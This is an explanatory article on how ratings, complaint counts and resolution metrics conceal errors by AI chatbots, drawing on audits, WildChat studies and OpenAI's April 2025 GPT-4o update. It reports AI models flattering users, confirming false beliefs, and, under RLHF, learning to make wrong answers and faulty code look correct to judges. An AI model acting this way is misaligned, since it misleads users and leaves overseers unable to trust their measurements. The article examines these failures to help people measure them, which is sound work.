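# How evaluation metrics and feedback channels can conceal user-facing AI errors

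## What is a user-facing error, and how does it drop out of the record?

A user-facing error is a wrong, missing or misleading output from an AI system that reaches the person who relies on it or is subject to its decision. Examples include a chatbot misstating a refund policy and a benefits decision based on the wrong income figure. Organisations that run such systems usually know how many of these errors are recorded, but not how many occur. The recorded number can be low because the system makes few errors or because most errors are never recorded.

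The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has a chatbot for people who owe tax. It thanks users for their feedback, but officials told auditors from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) that the agency neither collects nor reviews it. Officials had meanwhile credited chatbots with a drop in phone calls. The auditors tried the chatbot themselves, and their report, *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), describes broken links and ordinary search terms that it did not recognise. This chatbot picks from preprogrammed answers and is not generative AI, but failing to collect or review feedback would also hide a language model's mistakes.

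### Terms

A deployed system is an AI system in use by real users rather than under test. A pilot with real customers counts, since *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats a system as deployed once it is in "at least partial working operation". The developer is the organisation that builds the system or the model inside it. The operator is the organisation that runs it for its users (Rao and colleagues, like much of the literature, write "deployer"). One company can be both. When they are separate, as with the IRS and the vendor that maintains its chat software, knowledge of errors may not pass from one to the other, because the developer of a model often learns how people use it only if the operator monitors that use and reports back.

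An error in this sense need not hurt anyone, so the category is wider than the "AI incidents" that public databases collect. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) quotes the AI Incident Database's guide, which describes an entry as "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. If an AI system gives a wrong filing deadline and the user happens to check it elsewhere, that is an error but probably not an incident.

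Whether an output is wrong also depends on the standard used to judge it. An audit is a check of a system's outputs or records against a stated standard, by someone who did not produce them. TIGTA's auditors marked down a reply that linked to a tax form without explaining how to fill it in, but a more lenient checker might have let it pass. Two careful audits of the same system can therefore produce different error rates.

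A success metric is a number an operator uses to judge whether the system works, such as the average user rating or the number of complaints. Most success metrics are proxies, which are easy to measure and stand in for what the operator wants to know. Proxies are reasonable to use because counting wrong answers directly requires knowing the right ones, and Rao and colleagues report that correct labels for live outputs are often late, expensive or unavailable. The practitioners at their workshops also raised two well-known hazards of proxies. Goodhart's law is that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The streetlight effect is the habit of searching where data already exist.

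A feedback channel is any way for a user to tell the operator or an authority that something went wrong, such as a rating button, survey, complaint form or appeal.

### From an error to an entry in the log

Suppose that an operator relies on its users to learn about errors. Four things then have to happen before an error counts. The error occurs; the user notices it; the user reports it; and somebody at the operator logs the report as an error, instead of filing it as a general enquiry or closing the ticket. The true error rate is the share of all outputs that are wrong, whether or not anyone noticed. The recorded error rate is the share of all outputs that appear as errors in the operator's records. The relation between them is a multiplication:

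recorded error rate = true error rate × share noticed × share of those reported × share of those logged

Each share applies only to what remained after the previous step. The table shows invented numbers for an imaginary chatbot that gives a million answers in each of two periods.

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrong answers | 50,000 (5%) | 60,000 (6%) |
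| Noticed by users | 10,000 (20%) | 6,000 (10%) |
| Reported | 500 (5%) | 300 (5%) |
| Logged as errors | 300 (60%) | 180 (60%) |
| Recorded error rate | 0.03% | 0.018% |

In the first period, the recorded rate is about 167 times too low. This factor is 1 ÷ (0.20 × 0.05 × 0.60), so an operator with these three shares would undercount by the same factor whatever its true error rate.

The developer has updated the model between the two periods, and its answers sound more convincing. True errors rise by a fifth, and the share that users notice halves. The number of logged errors is therefore multiplied by 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, a fall of 40%. The operator's chart shows a marked improvement even though the system has got worse. With noticing halved, true errors would have to double for the chart to stay level.

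An operator cannot tell from a falling complaint count alone whether its system is making fewer errors or users are reporting a smaller share of them, because the count depends on four unknown quantities. Complaints could fall by 40% because errors fell by 40% and users behaved as before, or because errors stayed constant and the operator moved its complaint form somewhere harder to find.

The formula simplifies in two ways. It leaves out false alarms, where a user complains about a correct answer and the operator logs an error. It also uses averages, even though a bizarre or offensive reply is much easier to notice than a plausible wrong date, so logged errors will tend to be the conspicuous ones.

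Mengesha and colleagues describe a longer version of the same chain, which ends in a public incident database instead of an operator's log. Someone has to detect a harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and disclose it. The report then has to reach the database and fit its definitions. They write that biases at these stages "compound multiplicatively". They also estimate that chatbots encouraged the user, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million conversations with US users about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, and some of the 12 were safety tests or general news stories. The estimates are rough because they extrapolate from OpenAI's published figures to every other chatbot, but no plausible correction would account for such a large difference.

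That case also shows that counts can make a system look worse than it is. Database entries went up sixfold while the estimated number of such conversations tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, and the estimated share with a bad response fell from about 60% to about a third. More people were getting bad responses, but the chatbots were getting safer per conversation. A raw count mixes together how dangerous a system is, how many people use it and how readily anyone reports a problem.

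Complaint counts can show how errors change between two periods if their bias is stable, because the bias then cancels out in the comparison. Mengesha and colleagues make a form of this argument. An operator that catches one error in 167 every month can estimate the trend well, even though its count is useless as an estimate of the total. But this depends on the three shares staying constant, and there are grounds for doubting that they do.

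The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has measured such a chain among human staff in hospitals, with no AI involved. Its 2012 audit, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, estimated that those systems captured 14% of the harm suffered by patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, from 2025, reported that hospitals had captured about half of the harm events that the auditors had identified themselves. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the later one also includes surveillance systems other than incident reports. But if a hospital went from capturing 14% of harm to capturing 50%, its recorded harm would more than triple with no increase in actual harm, and a manager who read only the totals would conclude that care had become much worse.

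When a developer changes an AI model, the share of errors that users notice is the one most likely to shift. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training a model to give answers people approve of. They gave people a few minutes to judge whether outputs were correct. The training did not make the model better at the tasks, but it raised the rate at which the judges accepted wrong outputs by 24.1% on a question-answering task and 18.3% on a programming task. The models are old by now, but more recent work points the same way. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), an experiment with flawed chains of reasoning, people caught fewer errors when the model's tone was confident. Their trust in the model did not change, so a survey about trust would not have shown the difference.

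There is less evidence from ordinary use. Anthropic's *AI fluency index*, from February 2026, compares 1,209 conversations in which its model Claude produced an artifact (a finished piece of work, such as a document or a small program) with 8,621 in which it did not. Users were 5.2 percentage points less likely to identify missing context and 3.7 points less likely to check facts when there was an artifact. This is a correlation, and some of those users may have tested the result outside the chat.

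Users also don't necessarily learn from experience that a system is unreliable, because they often never find out that an answer was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that participants without feedback on the advice changed their answer to match the assistant's 89% of the time if they were initially unsure, and 44% of the time if they were confident. Reliance on a consistently unhelpful assistant fell to roughly chance level, 21%, only among participants who were initially confident and had feedback that it was unhelpful.

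None of these studies tracks how the share of errors that users notice in a live service changes from one model version to the next. They make it plausible that the share falls, but they don't show that it halves, as in the invented example. A user's silence in a chat log also doesn't reliably show that they missed an error. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) found no overt sign of trouble from the user in 79% of failed conversations, but some of those users may have noticed the mistake and left.

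An operator cannot work out the missing shares from its own past incidents, because those include only the failures that someone discovered. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in one working AI agent system, acknowledges this limit in its own data. No analysis of the discovered failures will reveal how many others there are. To estimate the true error rate, someone has to sample outputs without waiting for complaints and check them.

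### Blind spots, neglect and concealment

Three different situations can produce a large gap between the true and recorded error rates, so the gap alone is not evidence of bad faith. In an honest blind spot, the operator had no practical way to detect the errors with the information and knowledge it had. In convenient neglect, people could have run a check and had some reason to, but did not. In deliberate concealment, somebody knew of errors and acted to keep them out of the record, or to keep the record from people entitled to see it.

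Showing that a blind spot was honest requires asking what the operator could have seen. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) calls the blindness "structural" if no available signal could have distinguished the failure from normal running, and "incidental" if a known check would have caught it but nobody had put that check in place. Structural blindness is a good candidate for an honest blind spot. Incidental blindness could also be honest, since a small operator without AI specialists may never have heard of the check.

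Proving neglect therefore requires evidence of what people knew, such as earlier warnings or internal messages, and of how much effort the check would have taken. The IRS audit has a fairly clear example, from the live chats that human staff handle. Each closed chat should have one code for how it ended, yet the reports for 2023 and 2024 showed 635,684 codes for 613,056 chats. Managers told TIGTA that they knew the totals did not match and had not looked into why. General incentives are weaker evidence, because they make neglect likely across an industry without proving that any one operator was neglectful. For example, participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops complained that companies have little reason to report incidents and may avoid monitoring because of its cost.

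Evidence of concealment has to include an act, such as an instruction to relabel complaints, a deleted file or a knowingly false statement to a regulator. A suspiciously low number is not enough, because it can have other explanations. In the hospital audits, staff did not record many events because they did not regard them as harm, often under a narrow definition that the hospital used. In the companion memorandum, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, HHS OIG found that hospitals had reported only five of 15 captured events that federal or state rules required them to report. The count would be the same whether hospitals left out the other ten because they did not know the rules, did not care or wanted to avoid scrutiny.

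The IRS chatbot's thank-you message is harder to classify. It tells users that the agency is collecting their answers to improve the service, which is untrue. But TIGTA does not report that anyone intended to mislead, and an outsider could not distinguish a deliberate falsehood from a stock message that nobody revisited. On the published evidence, it is neglect. An audit can change that classification, because an operator that has read the findings and still leaves its survey responses unread no longer has the excuse of not knowing.

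## What do users' reactions and ratings reveal about errors?

If the IRS had read its chatbot's survey responses, it would have learned about the errors that taxpayers noticed and chose to mention. Chatbot operators usually have similar feedback from users' reactions during a conversation, such as correcting the system or repeating a request, and from the ratings some users give. Reactions reveal an error only if the user notices it. Ratings also depend on whether the user liked the answer, and people sometimes prefer wrong answers to right ones.

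### What users let pass

Potts and Sudhof studied invisible failures using WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to the chatbot in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations without names. Potts and Sudhof took the English-language conversations, removed immediate refusals and anything the collection's labels marked as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and randomly sampled 100,000 of the rest.

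AI models labelled the conversations in two stages. First, three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4) tagged each conversation turn by turn with signals from a fixed list. Fifty of the signals concern the AI, such as a factual error or a missed intent, and 13 concern the user, such as correcting the AI or expressing frustration. Then Opus 4.6 read a short summary of the tags, but not the conversation itself, and decided whether there had been a failure and whether the user had reacted to it.

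Opus found a failure in 62,557 conversations, or 63%. In 79% of these the failure was invisible, meaning that the user gave no overt sign of trouble. In 12% it was visible because the user corrected the AI, complained or asked again. The other 9% were mixed, because the user caught one problem and missed another. An operator that searched its logs for complaints and corrections would therefore find about a fifth of the failed conversations, and nearly half of those would also contain a problem the user had missed.

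Opus also sorted the invisible failures into types, and one conversation could have several. Three types are each more common than all the visible failures combined. In a "walkaway", the user stops writing without having reached their goal. In a "silent mismatch", the AI gives a plausible answer to a question the user didn't ask, and neither of them mentions it. In a "confidence trap", the AI states something false with complete certainty and the user accepts it. Most of the rarer types require a longer conversation. They include a drift away from the user's goal, a loop in which the AI repeats an answer the user has already corrected, and a contradiction the AI doesn't acknowledge.

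An operator could deal with some of these failures more easily than others. A user who walks away may know that the answer was bad and might say so if asked. A user in a confidence trap would say it was good, because they believe what the AI told them. Visibility also varies by subject. Visible failures were especially common relative to chance in software development, where users can run the code and see it break. Potts and Sudhof suggest that operators should worry more about the subjects in which few users complain.

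Conversations with only one user message inflate the 79% figure, and they make up most of the sample (63%, coincidentally the same as the failure rate). Someone who writes once has no later message in which to complain, so a failure in such a conversation is invisible almost by definition. Among conversations with several user messages, the invisible share was 50%, which is the better estimate of how often people let a failure pass when they continue the conversation.

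The walkaway category has a related problem: its definition treats the lack of a further message as a sign of failure, but people also stop writing when they have what they need. Opus had to judge from the tags whether the user's goal was still unmet, which proved difficult. When Opus and GPT-5.4 read the conversations themselves, they agreed on whether something was a walkaway only 49% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.16 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

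When the annotators read tag summaries instead of conversations, agreement on walkaways rose to 91% and kappa to 0.81. On whether a failure was visible, invisible, mixed or absent, kappa averaged over the categories was 0.74 with the summaries and 0.46 with the conversations. Potts and Sudhof chose the summaries for this reason, but two annotators who read the same short summary have less to disagree about, so the higher agreement doesn't show that the labels are more accurate. Agreement on the underlying tags was lower, with a kappa of 0.49 for factual errors and 0.46 for false confidence. All of these figures compare one AI model with another. Nobody can correct the totals for the annotator's mistakes without a sample that human experts have checked.

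Both authors work at Bigspin AI, an AI company (Potts is also at Stanford University), and they recommend that developers use their failure types for monitoring. This gives them some interest in reporting a large number, but they have published their code and data so that others can check it.

The conversations also come from old models. To see whether newer ones fail the same way, Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 single-message prompts from WildChat to Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. The failure rate dropped from 41.7% in the original answers to under 10% in the new ones, and most of the remaining failures were invisible. The drop is probably real, but Opus 4.6 was judging its own answers and those of comparable models, and may miss the same errors they do. The finding about invisibility adds little because the rerun had no users who could have reacted.

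The 41.7% is also hard to reconcile with the 63% for the full sample. If it held across all single-message conversations, about 98% of the longer ones would have to contain a failure. The smaller sample is probably not representative, so the fall within it is more informative than either rate.

In the rerun's tags, the number of answers that wandered off topic fell from 74 among the originals to zero with Sonnet 4.6, and the number that left the conversation stalled fell from 167 to eight. Answers that rested on an unstated assumption, a fault that is harder to notice, fell by only about a third, from 316 to 199. If this pattern is general, users will tend to notice a smaller share of errors as models improve. The evidence is thin, though, because the annotators agreed poorly on what counts as an unstated assumption (kappa 0.20).

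### Which users notice

Complaints would still be a fair sample of errors if every kind of user were equally likely to object. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) examined this using 1,000 English conversations a month, from May 2023 to July 2025, drawn from a later version of WildChat. They labelled the failures as before, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade the user's fluency with AI in each conversation as minimal, low, moderate or high, based on behaviours such as refining a request over several turns or passively accepting the AI's output.

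Conversations with highly fluent users contained failures more often than those with minimally fluent users (64% against 24%), at least partly because fluent users set harder tasks. But only 22.1% of the failures in highly fluent users' conversations were invisible, against 85.6% for minimally fluent users. Multiplying these shares by the failure rates, invisible failures occurred in roughly 14% of conversations with highly fluent users and 21% of those with minimally fluent users.

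| Per 100 conversations | Minimal fluency | High fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 24 | 64 |
| Invisible failure only | 21 | 14 |
| Visible failure only | 3 | 38 |
| Both | under 1 | 12 |

The least fluent users had more conversations in which a failure went entirely unremarked than the most fluent users, who had about 13 times as many purely visible failures per conversation. An operator that counted only the purely visible failures might therefore conclude that its system serves beginners well and experts badly. High fluency was also rare throughout the period, so a small group of users produced a disproportionate share of the visible evidence.

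Part of this result is true by definition. A user who questions and corrects the AI gets a high fluency grade for doing so, and the same behaviour makes a failure visible. Potts and Sudhof fitted a statistical model that controlled for the length of the conversation, the difficulty of the task and the subject. Fluency still predicted visibility, but such controls can't separate two labels based on the same behaviour. A less circular finding was that failures on harder tasks were less visible, other things being equal, so users seem least able to catch errors in the work they most need help with.

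While preparing the second study, Potts and Sudhof also found that 4,335 of the sampled conversations, about a quarter of the sample up to September 2024, were variations on one prompt. The prompt, which went viral in 2023, asked ChatGPT to write instructions for the image generator Midjourney, and the results often didn't match what the user had specified. The researchers left these conversations out of the fluency results, but the first study's selection rules would not have excluded them. The first study's 63% failure rate may therefore partly reflect the popularity of a single prompt that often failed.

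After these corrections, the 79% figure is too uncertain to use as a general estimate of how many errors users miss. The 50% figure for longer conversations is more reliable, though it depends on the same annotators. Even at that rate, an operator that relies on users' reactions would miss half of the failures in these conversations, where users had the best chance to object.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

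Many operators rely on ratings and don't read conversations for users' reactions. The best-documented case of ratings misleading a developer is an update to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI ran in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tended to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

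OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them on things such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

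OpenAI then checked the updated model in several ways. Offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts without real users, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version while others kept the old one, and compared ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Users with the new version seemed to like it. Experienced staff also chatted with the model at length, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", and some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy, so it had no sycophancy score to weigh against the positive results.

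Despite a few people's negative impressions, OpenAI launched an update that had good test results, citing positive signals from users. It later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

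The New York Times later reported, according to the technology news site The Decoder, that the version that became the update, called "HH" internally, won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic, but management approved it anyway to prioritise engagement. This account conflicts with OpenAI's postmortem, which says that the hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style.

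The two accounts imply different kinds of failure. According to OpenAI, the company had vague warnings and no suitable test. That is close to an honest oversight, although the company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and could have built the test. According to the newspaper, managers received a specific, correct diagnosis and overrode it. Neither account describes concealment, and OpenAI published its postmortem within a week of the rollback.

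The same investigation, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), says that OpenAI's leaders had already received a wave of puzzling emails in March. The writers described incredible conversations with ChatGPT and felt that it understood them as no person ever had. A system that sorts messages into complaints and compliments would have counted these as compliments.

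### Why people approve of wrong answers

OpenAI's A/B test may have been a sound experiment. If a developer randomly assigns enough users to each version, a difference in ratings between the two groups is an effect of the version. But the test only shows which version people rate higher or return to, and the developer has to assume that this version also has fewer errors.

That assumption can fail because someone who asks a question usually doesn't know the answer. At the moment of rating they can judge whether the reply is clear, friendly and confident and whether it agrees with what they already thought. They often can't judge whether it is true. The share of answers that users approve of is then a mixture:

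approval rate = share correct × approval of correct answers + share wrong × approval of wrong answers

Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time, and users approve of 90% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 82%. An update makes it more persuasive but slightly less accurate. It is now right 75% of the time, and users still approve of 90% of its correct answers but now approve of 80% of its wrong ones. The approval rate rises to 87.5%, although the error rate has risen from 20% to 25%. A larger A/B test would measure the rise in approval more precisely and make the developer more confident in the worse version.

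The numbers are invented, but experiments show that people do give higher ratings to answers that mislead them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about personal conflicts. They first found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often, on average, than human advisers did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

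They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had already reported two of them in a preprint with the same title. In the first two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a quarrel from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to endorse the user's actions about as often as commercial models do, and another version not to.

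Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the source more, and said they were 13% more likely to return for similar questions. But in the live chats, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. These effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. Many participants described the sycophantic AI as "objective" or "fair", so a survey question about bias would not have revealed the problem either.

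It's less clear that the sycophantic replies in the live chats were errors, because nobody outside the conversation knew who had been in the wrong, and some participants may have deserved the endorsement. For the imagined quarrels, the forum had given a verdict, and participants there also gave higher ratings to the reply that contradicted it. The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral reply, so some of the difference in ratings may come from a dislike of criticism rather than a taste for flattery. This distinction hardly matters to an operator, since either one would lower the rating of an accurate but unwelcome answer.

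*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined a sample of 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic. The study looked for conversations that could "disempower" users by leaving them with false beliefs, making moral judgements for them or taking over decisions that depend on their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In one pattern, users presented elaborate theories of persecution and Claude emphatically confirmed them.

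The researchers classified more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average, for all three kinds of risk.

The researchers also separated out conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened. When users had sent messages that the AI wrote for them, or had adopted its moral judgements, they often expressed regret, such as "it wasn't me", and the share of thumbs-up was well below average. When users had come to hold false beliefs, the share was above average. Most of these users still held the beliefs, and some had acted on them by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. So users seem to have rated harmful conversations poorly only when they recognised the harm, and may even have rated them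 better than average when they didn't.

This is a correlation, and people choose whether to rate, so rated conversations differ from ordinary ones. The rating covers the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. The labels came from an AI model and are imperfect. Still, Sharma and colleagues reasonably argue that these ratings should have been low if users had noticed and disliked what was happening.

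### Training on approval

A developer that monitors user ratings can misjudge its system, and training on those ratings can make the misjudgement worse. An error lowers the rating only when the user detects it, whereas hesitation, contradictions and clumsy reasoning lower the rating whether or not the answer is wrong. Training for high ratings therefore discourages signs of error much more strongly than it discourages errors that have no signs. A model can improve its ratings either by being right more often or by showing fewer signs of error when it is wrong.

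Wen and colleagues trained two small language models on human feedback, one to answer questions about long stories and the other to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers and ten computing students judged outputs from before and after the training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. After the training, the judges' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed, and the judges accepted more wrong outputs.

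The judges' comments suggest how this happened. Before training, the story model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed the error. After training, its arguments were consistent and its made-up evidence was more convincing. The programming model's faulty programs became harder to read and tended to pass the few tests a judge would think to write. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but usually failed the judge's first one.

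Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, have since found serious problems in this experiment. The training code cut off the stories so early that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, never saw the story. Because the model being trained usually lacked the information to answer correctly, and the reward model could not check its answers, training could only teach the model to be persuasive.

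The critics corrected these faults in one of the three set-ups and also switched to a newer base model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of staying flat. When they restored the cut-off stories but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. They did not repeat the tests with human judges or rerun the programming task, where training had also cut some inputs short. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, though the original paper doesn't mention it.

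This makes the experiment much weaker evidence about ordinary training. Its effect sizes should not be applied to commercial models, whose developers can make sure that the scorer sees the relevant text. But the critique also shows that rewarding approval made the model more accurate when the scorer could see the story, whereas approval and accuracy diverged when it could not. Many users are like the scorer that never saw the story, because they ask a chatbot about a contract or a medical leaflet to avoid reading it. Chandna and colleagues make a similar distinction between paid annotators and users. They accept that optimising for feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that the problem has already appeared in production systems that optimised for user feedback.

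Developers can counteract the incentive with other training signals. One such signal comes from preference models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer and are used to score answers during training. Sharma and colleagues tested one that had also been trained for honesty and harmlessness. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that invited disempowering answers, and kept the 360 most likely to draw them. Claude then generated up to 32 answers to each, and the researchers selected the one the preference model scored highest. The selected answers were about as disempowering as the average answer. So the bias in users' raw ratings did not carry over strongly into this model, but the model did not reduce the problem either. The GPT-4o episode is consistent with the idea that other signals can counteract the incentive, since OpenAI said user feedback caused harm by weakening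 a signal that had been holding sycophancy back. But OpenAI gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

A developer that keeps ratings out of the training data but releases only the versions that win A/B tests is still selecting for whatever raises the tests' metrics. This selection is much weaker than training, because each test yields one decision about a whole update rather than a correction to every answer. Over dozens of updates, it could still favour versions that please users or keep them coming back.

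### What a thumbs-down is worth

Ratings can still reveal errors. OpenAI defended its use of the thumbs data on the ground that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". This is plausible, because users who bother to complain often have a concrete reason, such as code that doesn't run or a request that the model ignored. The low ratings for conversations that users regretted also support the claim, as does OpenAI's reversal of the GPT-4o update within days, which was prompted partly by user feedback. But the flattery in that update was so blatant that many people objected once everyone had the new version, and a subtler fault might not have produced the same response.

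OpenAI gave no figure for "usually", and users can also give a thumbs-down to a correct answer they didn't want to hear. In Cheng and colleagues' study, participants gave lower ratings to replies that said they were in the wrong, even when the forum had agreed that they were. A thumbs-down on a piece of code is therefore better evidence of a fault than one on advice about a quarrel.

Knowing how often a thumbs-down points to a real fault doesn't tell an operator how many faulty answers get one. Suppose that 90% of thumbs-downs point to a real fault, but users give one to only 1% of faulty answers. The operator would have a reliable list of faults to fix, but the list would omit 99% of the faulty answers. A missing thumbs-down would therefore be almost no evidence that an answer was correct.

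Operators can reasonably read negative ratings to find faults and investigate a sudden rise in them after an update, but it doesn't make sense to treat the share of thumbs-up as an accuracy rate, particularly when the developer has trained the system on the same ratings. OpenAI changed its rules in this direction, committing to block a launch over problems such as hallucination or deception based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process.

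Operators can also ask for ratings later. OpenAI said after the rollback that it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Someone who has sent the message or filed the form may know by then whether the advice was any good, and the regretful users in Sharma and colleagues' data show that people rate an AI lower when they find out its advice was bad. But a delay doesn't help if the user never finds out, because a person who still believes a false answer a month later will still rate it highly.

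## How can a system score well while it gives users wrong answers or none?

Operators also judge their systems by numbers that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as how many conversations end without help from staff or how long callers wait. An operator can calculate these numbers correctly and still get a good score for a poor service. The number may be a poor proxy for the real goal, leave out the contacts that failed, or rest on responses from only some users. If the operator adds several scores together, high scores on other measures can offset wrong answers.

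### Counting silence as success

Companies that sell AI agents for customer service usually describe the agents' performance with three rates. The containment rate is the share of conversations that end without a handoff to staff. The deflection rate is the share of contacts that the system ends or diverts so that staff don't handle them, for example by sending a caller to a web page. The resolution rate is the share of conversations in which, by the operator's definition, the system solved the problem.

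A customer who gives up counts towards containment and deflection, because no member of staff had to deal with them. Some vendors distinguish these customers from those who got help. *Resolution rate optimization*, a guide from the vendor Ada, reports contained and resolved conversations separately. After a contained conversation ends, even if the customer hung up, Ada's AI agent judges whether the customer's problem was resolved. Other definitions make the distinction less clear. The IRS has a single code for "resolved or deflected", and Microsoft defines deflection as the share of requests "resolved through self-service", but counts requests as resolved more loosely than that wording suggests.

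Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agent effectiveness* divides resolved sessions into "confirmed", where the user says the conversation was a success, and "implied", where the user says nothing. For agents that use generative AI, a session counts as an implied resolution if it times out while the agent isn't waiting for the user's input.

The software company Intercom bills by a similar rule, charging operators $0.99 for each resolution by its AI agent, Fin. A resolution can be confirmed, or Intercom can assume one because the customer left after an answer without asking for more help. According to the company's help page, this includes customers who leave out of frustration. On the phone, a call counts as resolved if it disconnects "for any reason" after one answer. A conversation can count as resolved even after the customer has asked for a person, if the operator has set Fin to collect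 more information first and the customer doesn't reply.

Intercom does have safeguards. It cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, and it doesn't charge when Fin detects frustration and hands the customer to a person. It also doesn't count a resolution if the customer goes silent after Fin asks a clarifying question, because Fin hasn't given an answer yet.

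Under that last rule, if a customer is about to give up, an agent that guesses at an answer is credited with a resolution, while one that asks what the customer meant is not. Nothing in Intercom's or Microsoft's documentation suggests that either company trains its agents to guess. But an operator that tried two configurations and kept the one with the higher resolution rate could end up favoring guessing.

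The table shows how the rates can diverge, using invented numbers for 1,000 conversations and Intercom's rules.

| What happened | Conversations | Contained | Counted as resolved | Solved by the bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot solves the problem, customer says so | 300 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bot solves the problem, customer leaves silently | 250 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bot gives a wrong answer, customer leaves silently | 200 | Yes | Yes | No |
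| Bot asks a question, customer leaves | 50 | Yes | No | No |
| Customer asks for a person and gets one | 200 | No | No | No |
| Rate | | 80% | 75% | 55% |

Intercom's reporting template lists confirmed and assumed resolutions separately, so the operator in this example would know that customers had confirmed 30% of the conversations as resolved and that another 45% were assumed resolved because the customers said nothing more. The operator couldn't tell how many of those silent customers got what they needed. The true share of resolved conversations could even be below 30%, since people sometimes thank a chatbot for a false answer.

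Some definitions of a resolved case are stricter. According to *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, Zendesk counts an automated resolution only after 72 hours of inactivity and an AI check that the agent's response was relevant, though a relevant answer can still be wrong. Microsoft's list of metrics includes first-contact resolution, the share of cases with no return contact within seven days. In October 2026, New York City's consumer protection department proposed rules on automated customer service, which Brinsa (2026) discusses in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*. According to his website, Chatbots Behaving Badly, businesses would have to count interactions with customers who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours. A customer may return with a new question, so a repeat contact doesn't prove that the system failed, but a high rate would be a reason to read the conversations.

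### How often do the two differ?

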